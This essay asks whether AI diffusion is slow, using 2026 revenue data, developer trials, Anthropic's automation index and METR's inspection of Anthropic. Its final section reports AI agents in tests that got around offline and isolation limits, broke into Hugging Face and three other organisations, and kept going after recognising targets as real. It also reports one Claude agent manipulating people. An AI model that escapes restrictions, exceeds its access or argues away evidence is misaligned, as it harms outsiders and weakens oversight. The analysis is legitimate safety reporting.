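Spending has grown far faster than the number of users. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. After an amended filing in November, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Subtracting the earlier quarters from the 2025 total leaves about $2 billion for the last three months of that year.

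| Measure | Late 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 18% (November) | 22% (July) | 1.2-fold |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | at least threefold |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $2 billion (October to December) | $17 billion (July to September) | about eightfold |

The growth rates are not directly comparable. A share of firms that starts at 18 percent cannot grow more than 5.6-fold, while revenue and time horizons have no such limit. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the horizon may have grown by much more than threefold. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Tripling the length of task a model can finish also does not make it three times as useful to a firm that has no tasks that long.

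Still, a small number of companies were buying a great deal of AI within months of its release. Kharazian calculates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. The top 1 percent of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. If the top 1 percent doubled their spending and no other firm changed its own, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers would rise by 80 percent and the adoption rate would stay the same. Anthropic's filing also shows concentrated spending, with about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 coming from five customers.

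Growth at Anthropic also came largely from existing customers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Total revenue over the preceding twelve months had grown about thirteenfold. If the two figures cover the same period, existing customers account for about 70 percent of the new total. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900, and some of them were smaller customers who had increased their spending.

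This evidence suggests that the aggressive adopters in the AI Futures Project's argument exist, move within months, and are mainly in software. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support may be following, as its share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian finds that AI spending is not spreading outside the leading sectors.

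In 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland debated with Steve Newman, in the comments on Second Thoughts, what AI revenue shows about the technology's real-world ability. Kokotajlo said that revenue is closely related to what AI can do in the real world, and that laboratory revenue had overtaken the AI 2027 forecast. In that scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Lifland argued that the revenue trend deserved much more weight than anecdotes about firms struggling to integrate AI. Newman agreed that the revenue was extraordinary for so young a technology, but thought it low for models as capable as their benchmark scores imply. He took the shortfall as a sign of integration problems and of abilities too uneven for the scores to capture.

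Both can be right, since revenue depends on how good AI is and on how widely firms have learned to use it. We can't tell from a rise in revenue which of these changed. The comparison with AI 2027 also doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who forecast that AI would affect the economy slowly, not that it would sell poorly.

Falling prices also make it harder to judge AI use from spending. AI companies charge businesses mostly by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent in one month, while spending on tokens rose by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. At those rates, Ramp's customers were buying about 28 percent more tokens for about 1 percent more money. But token counts overstate the growth in use, because an AI agent that works for an hour on its own uses far more tokens than a chatbot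 answering a question.

Price cuts explain little of the fall in Anthropic's revenue growth from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back raises third-quarter growth only to 52 percent. The estimate leaves out customers who moved to cheaper models, but the remaining drop is so large that it probably has other causes too, such as the heaviest users running out of new things to automate.

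### More code, few more products

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects, because programmers took up AI early, use it heavily and need no licence to do so. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, while software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads did not rise to match.

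Under the lag formula, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as often, coding must have taken up roughly 36 percent of the time that goes into a release (p = 0.36). Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and get it to users, so even infinitely fast coding would raise the number of releases by only 56 percent. This estimate assumes that the steps follow one another and that the top figure of 180 percent is typical. It may not be, and smaller gains in coding would imply a larger p. The estimate also assumes that AI can't speed up the other steps, but a better model could take over some of the checking.

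Larger firms show a similar gap between using AI and profiting from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reported that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of firms that saw any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years.

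Such reports are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. If staff use AI for 1.5 hours a week and work a quarter faster during that time, productivity would rise by less than 1 percent, which an executive could easily miss amid the ordinary ups and downs of a business. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, the same as Cowen's guess for the whole economy. They also expect AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent, while their employees expect it to add 0.5 percent.

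We would expect figures like these whether or not the speed of diffusion depends on the pace of capability gains. If it does, they would reflect an early stage, when AI does the easier part of the work and people still do the rest. Both camps had agreed in advance that the years before strong AGI would look much like this.

### Revenue and the capability index

The group behind AI 2027 estimates that AI revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If better models cause this growth, diffusion, or at least spending, would depend on capability, and a faster takeoff would bring faster uptake.

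Epoch puts the recent rise in the index at 14 to 15 points a year, so revenue should grow about nine- or tenfold a year. At first sight, Anthropic's revenue fits this, having grown 9.4-fold in 2024, 11.9-fold in 2025 and about thirteenfold in the twelve months to September 2026. OpenAI's revenue fits badly because it grew only a little over threefold in 2025, although the company's models also kept improving that year. Its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

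When two quantities both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates stays fixed whether or not one drives the other. Anthropic's revenue would have risen by about as much per index point if sales staff, falling prices or publicity had caused the growth. Causation may also run backwards, since revenue pays for the computing power that makes models better. Separating these explanations requires a period when the pace of capability gains changed, as it did in 2024. On Epoch's figures, the index had been rising about 8 points a year before April 2024. By the AI 2027 group's rule, revenue should have grown a little over threefold a year until then and tenfold a year afterwards. Anthropic's growth hardly changed. However, the company was very small in 2023, and tiny companies can grow ninefold for reasons that have little to do with a benchmark.

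The rule fits shorter periods no better. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 35-fold in the second quarter of 2026 and less than fivefold in the third, but the index did not swing that much. Quarterly revenue also changes when a large customer signs up or cuts back, or when computing power runs short. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to capacity bought at short notice, which suggests that demand had exceeded its plans.

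The rule also has to fail eventually. Suppose the AI industry earns $100 billion a year. Under the rule, a 45-point rise in the index would multiply that by 1,000, to $100 trillion, roughly the world's current annual output. At the present rate of progress, the index would rise that much in about three years. In a fast takeoff it might do so in months, and revenue could not keep up unless the world economy grew enormously in the same months, which would require factories, laws and working habits to change just as fast.

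## Experiments and laboratory records on AI doing AI research

Customers, factories and laws limit how fast AI revenue can grow, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for any of them. If the model greatly speeds up that research, capabilities could advance quickly while the rest of the economy is still adopting earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually, and critics suspect that their forecast of slow change depends on that expectation more than they admit. In 2026 several groups tried to measure how far the automation had gone.

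### Laboratories as adopters

The AI Futures Project argues that the usual reasons for slow adoption hardly apply inside an AI laboratory, because it has few regulations to satisfy and its staff know more about using AI models than anyone else. In the AI 2027 scenario, the laboratories' own use of AI drives the rise to superintelligence, so slow adoption by other firms would not prevent it.

The laboratories' own records support the claim that they adopt AI quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the company's newly accepted code in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. American factories took thirty years to increase their use of electric power by about as much. Laboratories also use models that nobody else can buy. The Indian Express'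 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. By October, staff were estimating how much the most capable internal model helped them, so they had adopted it within about three months of the end of its training.

Fast uptake does not guarantee a large gain, as the first electric motors showed. Anthropic has found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and that its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A laboratory therefore has to reorganise its work too, though it can do so without a regulator's permission. The AI Futures Project is right that most of the external bottlenecks in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument are absent inside a laboratory, but the research itself could still slow the laboratory down.

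Narayanan and Kapoor forecast gradual automation partly because AI development already relies heavily on AI, but a gradual increase can be fast. If research sped up by 10 percent every month, no single month would mark the start of self-improvement, yet after two years research would be nearly ten times as fast. Gradual automation keeps a takeoff slow only if the gains shrink as automation proceeds. They could shrink because AI gets stuck on the harder parts of research, or because those parts take time that faster coding doesn't reduce.

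### Two research questions for AI agents

Most tests of AI doing AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a training program, and let a computer check the result. Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) directly tested the harder parts of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They wanted questions that would force the agent to decide what to test, what would count as an answer and when to start again.

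They took two such questions from papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 for model usage, plus credits for specialised chips to run experiments, and it could search the web and delegate work to other agents. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper.

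They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, reviewing the literature, repairing rented machines that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

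The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

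Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. If AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, that matters for forecasts of takeoff, because a system that reliably recognises good research could be used to train others to produce it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewer was any good, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

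To check whether the failures were specific to one model or its software, the team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool. That agent did better at finding a realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the agents had to submit something even if they found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. They disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. I doubt that allowing for any of this would turn papers this weak into good ones. But the headline on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, "AI agents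 can't yet do open-ended AI research", is a broad conclusion to draw from two questions.

A more serious problem with using the result to forecast takeoff is that the experiment tested complete delegation, and laboratories don't have to work that way. A researcher could choose the question, look at the agent's plan after five hours, tell it to use better data and let it run the next hundred experiments. She would finish sooner than if she worked alone, even though the agent would have failed without her. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving well-defined measures.

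### Developers with and without AI

Randomised trials can measure how much AI speeds up people who stay in charge of the work. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. According to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), a post on a personal blog, 16 experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

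METR (2026) reported a larger follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI (interval: 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower). The 47 new developers were 4 percent faster (interval: 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

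METR believes the true gains were larger than it measured, because its method had become less reliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, if a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two, AI saves 24 percent across all ten. If she keeps the last two out of the trial, METR measures 10 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Developers who had several agents working at once could not say how long any single task had taken.

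The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger gains in the same data. TFD estimates that AI made tasks 6 percent faster overall, 12 percent faster where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25 percent faster for the developer who gained most. This suggests typical gains in late 2025 were modest even on promising tasks. But TFD could only analyse tasks that developers had submitted, so the tasks they most wanted to do with AI are still missing.

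The trials therefore provide little evidence about the models of 2026, and they did not cover AI research. Their results can also go out of date quickly. A forecaster who had relied on the 2025 slowdown would have concluded that AI was holding back its own development. Within a year, METR thought it likely that newer tools were speeding developers up, though it called its data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

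### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Laboratories have the most direct evidence about AI research, but they also have an interest in how that evidence looks. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which is roughly the gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

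Anthropic's tests of Claude show uneven skills. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another project, teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Those rules probably explain much of the contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had no score to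 improve.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers took a wrong turn at, say, one decision in ten, a model that won 64 percent of those cases and 20 percent of the rest would improve on about 24 percent of all their decisions. Such a model would be useful for second opinions but not for running the project.

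In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3, where AI collaborates closely with people, or AL4, and none was at AL5.

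Claude rated the tasks using internal records such as Slack messages. Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, reports that Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so the line between collaborating and leading is unclear even to the people doing the work. I trust the direction of the index much more than the 26 percent figure.

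Claude led 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent of the work in the months from March to August. The increase was gradual, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, with no sudden jump to self-improvement, and it took five months. If the share kept growing by five points a month, Claude would lead all of the work by about November 2027, but that is unlikely because AI probably took over the easiest work first. Globaia also describes Epoch AI's map of 62 tasks at AI laboratories, in which AI typically leads tasks such as writing code and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, decide which models to release and divide up the computing power. Claude's share could therefore rise quickly and then stall.

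OpenAI has made a similar claim with less data. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kirgis and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such announcements. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the claim doesn't appear in the 81-page technical document on the models.

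Sceptics question what these records measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, argues that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control, and that AI able to do everything people do will need new ideas. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If Naam is right, laboratories may be delegating more of the work that AI could already do, without AI getting much better at the rest. Automation figures would then rise for a while and level off. Marcus's point is fair for the code figures, but it applies less well to a company whose models start improving faster, because a takeoff consists of faster improvement, whoever is in control.

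### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Anthropic's own estimates of its pace rose during the autumn. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the company had not found a sustained doubling of that pace. The document published with that model put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on work inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, is the main new evidence since the Automation Index.

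METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 mainly because METR also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released.

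The acceleration is hard to see from outside because those models are unreleased. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one large step, at Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. That is why Epoch's public index still seemed to be on its old trend in September. The index jumped in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, but a single jump is not enough to establish a new trend.

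The estimated acceleration also depends on which companies' models the trend includes. It fell to 1.4 times when METR added other companies' models, according to Globaia. That figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and partly catching up, but too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two other doubts that METR raised. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

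METR attributed 80 percent of the speedup to AI based on the researchers' own judgement, which outsiders can't check because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. METR had reason to want outsiders to see the data, since it found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

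The estimate surprised both sceptics and people who worry about fast takeoffs. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, believes that Anthropic has already passed the point its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

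On 10 November the AI Futures Project put METR's figures into its forecasting model. Counted multiplicatively, 80 percent of a doubling is a speedup of about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8), which is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, the project's most bullish forecaster had given such a fast pace less than a 4 percent chance. All six forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

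Globaia cites three writers at the publication Scheme, who point out that METR's data are consistent with either a one-time jump in the pace of AI progress or a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the jump happened once and the new pace holds, AI will make as much progress in 2027 as it would have made in about two years at the old rate. In the AI Futures Project's model, a loop produces four or five years' worth. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the one-time jump without changing their thesis.

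*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not settle their disagreement. But the one-time jump and the loop predict different results for 2027. Anthropic's index should keep climbing at about 29 points a year under the first, and should speed up under the second.

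### Compute, experiments and judgement

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next twelve months. But it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the inspection. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the conclusion, so we have to look for bottlenecks in public evidence.

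METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. More research labour, most of it from AI, therefore apparently sped up progress while training compute grew no faster than before. That counts against the idea that researchers were already spending nearly all their time waiting for chips. It does not show what would happen if AI multiplied the workforce a thousandfold on the same chips, the case on which the growth models disagree, because Anthropic's supply kept growing throughout. Training is also only one use of compute, and laboratories need more of it to test ideas.

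The evidence of automation in research is strongest for running experiments. The agents that failed in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran their experiments without trouble, and Claude's 52-fold speedup shows how far a model can get when a computer can score its work. Experiments will still take time, but people are no longer the main reason for that.

Judgement is the most plausible bottleneck left. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because employees gave their estimates little thought and partly because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. If the twelvefold gain were real, it would be surprising that AI made the company only 1.7 times as fast. One explanation, using the lag formula, is that the tasks AI does twelve times as fast used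 to take about 45 percent of the total time. In that case, even infinitely fast help with those tasks would raise the overall speedup only to 1.8.

This limit holds only while AI's share of the work stays the same. If AI also took over half of the remaining 55 percent and did it just as fast, research would go about three times as fast as without AI. The share that Claude leads grew twenty-five points in five months, so the limit has been changing. If the true gains on each task are smaller, AI would already affect more than 45 percent of the work, leaving less for judgement to slow down.

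Anthropic argues that AI progress may keep speeding up even if AI lacks much judgement. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Narayanan thinks the creativity of many thousands of researchers matters more than this incremental work. The two Kirgis papers support him on what AI can do alone, and METR's estimate supports Anthropic on how much AI without such creativity can speed people up. This evidence doesn't show whether incremental work would run out of good ideas after a few years without people to supply them.

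The premise that AI cannot speed up AI research at all is no longer tenable, and the premise that it cannot do so greatly now depends on a bottleneck that nobody has measured well. Narayanan and Kapoor need neither premise if the delays outside the laboratory persist. Anthropic, unexpectedly, supports them on this, writing that recursive self-improvement alone would not imply an immediate change in industrial production or the organisation of society. It notes that a more intelligent system still can't find out what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it.

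The past year seems to support this. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, while the share of American firms using AI rose only from about 17 percent to about 25 percent. But the test was incomplete because, as of October, Anthropic had not released the strongest of the models behind that doubling, so no outside firm could have adopted them.

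## AI systems that act before anyone adopts them

An AI model can harm a firm that has never adopted it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. None of the four had chosen to use the systems that entered their networks. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis rests partly on the premise that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it. These cases cast doubt on that premise.

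### Whether a test counts as deployment

In their guide on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this premise that people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development", because a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects and gives people many chances to step in. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Adoption therefore filters out systems that misbehave, because a system has to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

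The filter protects people only if the early trials are harmless, and laboratories run their models a great deal before anyone outside can buy them. Some of this is *internal deployment*, in which a laboratory uses its own models for its own work. This fits the essay's definition of adoption, because the laboratory has decided to use the model. Safety tests fit it less well, because the laboratory is only finding out what the model can do, often with the usual safeguards switched off. Training is also an awkward case, because in reinforcement learning developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, and many of those tasks now involve running programs on real computers.

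Narayanan and Kapoor could call this deployment, since somebody chose to run the system. Their premise would still hold, but it would no longer support their conclusion. Under that definition, a laboratory deploys a model as soon as training begins, so institutions have no time to prepare between development and deployment, and the speed of development matters. If deployment instead means putting a system to use in the world, institutions have that time, but harm can occur during it.

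*Self-deployment* is a useful name for an AI system acting in the world in a way that no person or institution chose to adopt. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to press descriptions of the 2026 incidents as "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", because such metaphors treat software as a mind and mislead regulators. The term self-deployment doesn't imply that the system wants to be free. A chemical can also leak from a laboratory, without wanting to, and affect people who never adopted it.

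### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was running a test of 898 problems in breaking into software, 198 of which none of its models had solved before. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they got around both restrictions. They shared messages, and when they got stuck, they searched other companies' systems for answers. On 11 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were.

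According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials its services use. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI adds that some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police.

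That ended the harm at Hugging Face, but the agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to start shutting down the tests. This was 68 days after the first message between agents, sent during training on 12 May. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. But the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of these findings, and they allowed testing to resume after repairs. Unlike the owners of the paperclip robot, OpenAI missed its early chances to step in.

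The same case undermines another of Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations. Their 2025 essay mentions an AI player in a boat-racing game that circled forever to collect points instead of finishing the race. They predicted that agents trained in this way would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world settings. OpenAI appears to use the same game to illustrate its account. OpenAI's agents had already found most of the answers, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly thought the scoring program would demand more. The attacks gained them no points, so the agents were ineffective at their own task but still dangerous to a company that had nothing to do with it.

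### Three organisations that had not adopted Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had entered real organisations' systems in six of them. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

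| Model under test | Harm to outsiders | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | The model's reasoning identified the company as real in all four runs, but none stopped for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 systems, and took a security company's credentials | The download site's own security removed the software after about an hour |
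| Internal research model | Broke into one company's online application | The model stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. That seems fair for the open internet connection, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after the evidence had changed. Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

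The download site removed the harmful software automatically, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July only because it went looking. There may be others in records that nobody has searched.

At a rate of six in 141,006, a million runs would produce about 43 intrusions. A better test environment should lower the rate, but as laboratories hand more of their research to AI, they will also run more agents. Faster automation of research could therefore increase the number of intrusions while the share of businesses using AI hardly changes.

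*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) places three recent incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. In one, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during tests that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted. Nobody had specifically authorised what the models did in these cases. Permission to run a test is therefore a poor substitute for a normal adoption decision, in which the affected organisation can refuse.

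### The pauses that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began to turn up suspicious runs. OpenAI locked away the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant.

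Accidents can slow a takeoff, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument with a limit on AI research that their essay did not include. The limit is weak because the companies decide when to slow down and when to speed up again. METR's inspection of Anthropic found that the company's pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled, even though the work overlapped with the aftermath of the incidents. A company that expected a rival to continue would also have less reason to stop.

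OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false. It hopes eventually to shut down dangerous activity automatically. This rule shortens the kind of delay that mattered most in July, the weeks between the first warning and the decision to stop.

### What friction protects

The slow stages of adoption delay AI's benefits more reliably than they delay its harms. A hospital that wants AI to find weaknesses in its network has to choose a supplier and get funding and legal approval. An agent can break into the hospital without any of these steps. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point about human attackers, and it applies equally to an agent that nobody has told to attack. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside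 investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

Slow adoption and practical obstacles still protect people from some harms. If hospitals are slow to let AI prescribe drugs, they avoid the mistakes it would have made. Biological attacks require materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments can guard each of these without restricting AI models. These barriers are easiest to bypass when the harm can be done entirely through software, which is also where AI has improved fastest.

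The 2026 cases are also consistent with a much calmer view, because the known harm was limited and ordinary precautions would probably have prevented much of it. Claude got into the three organisations through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

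Narayanan and Kapoor recommended measures like these in 2025, along with circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. If companies can prevent such incidents with safeguards they already have, the incidents are a reason for better engineering and management and do not show that AI has escaped normal control.

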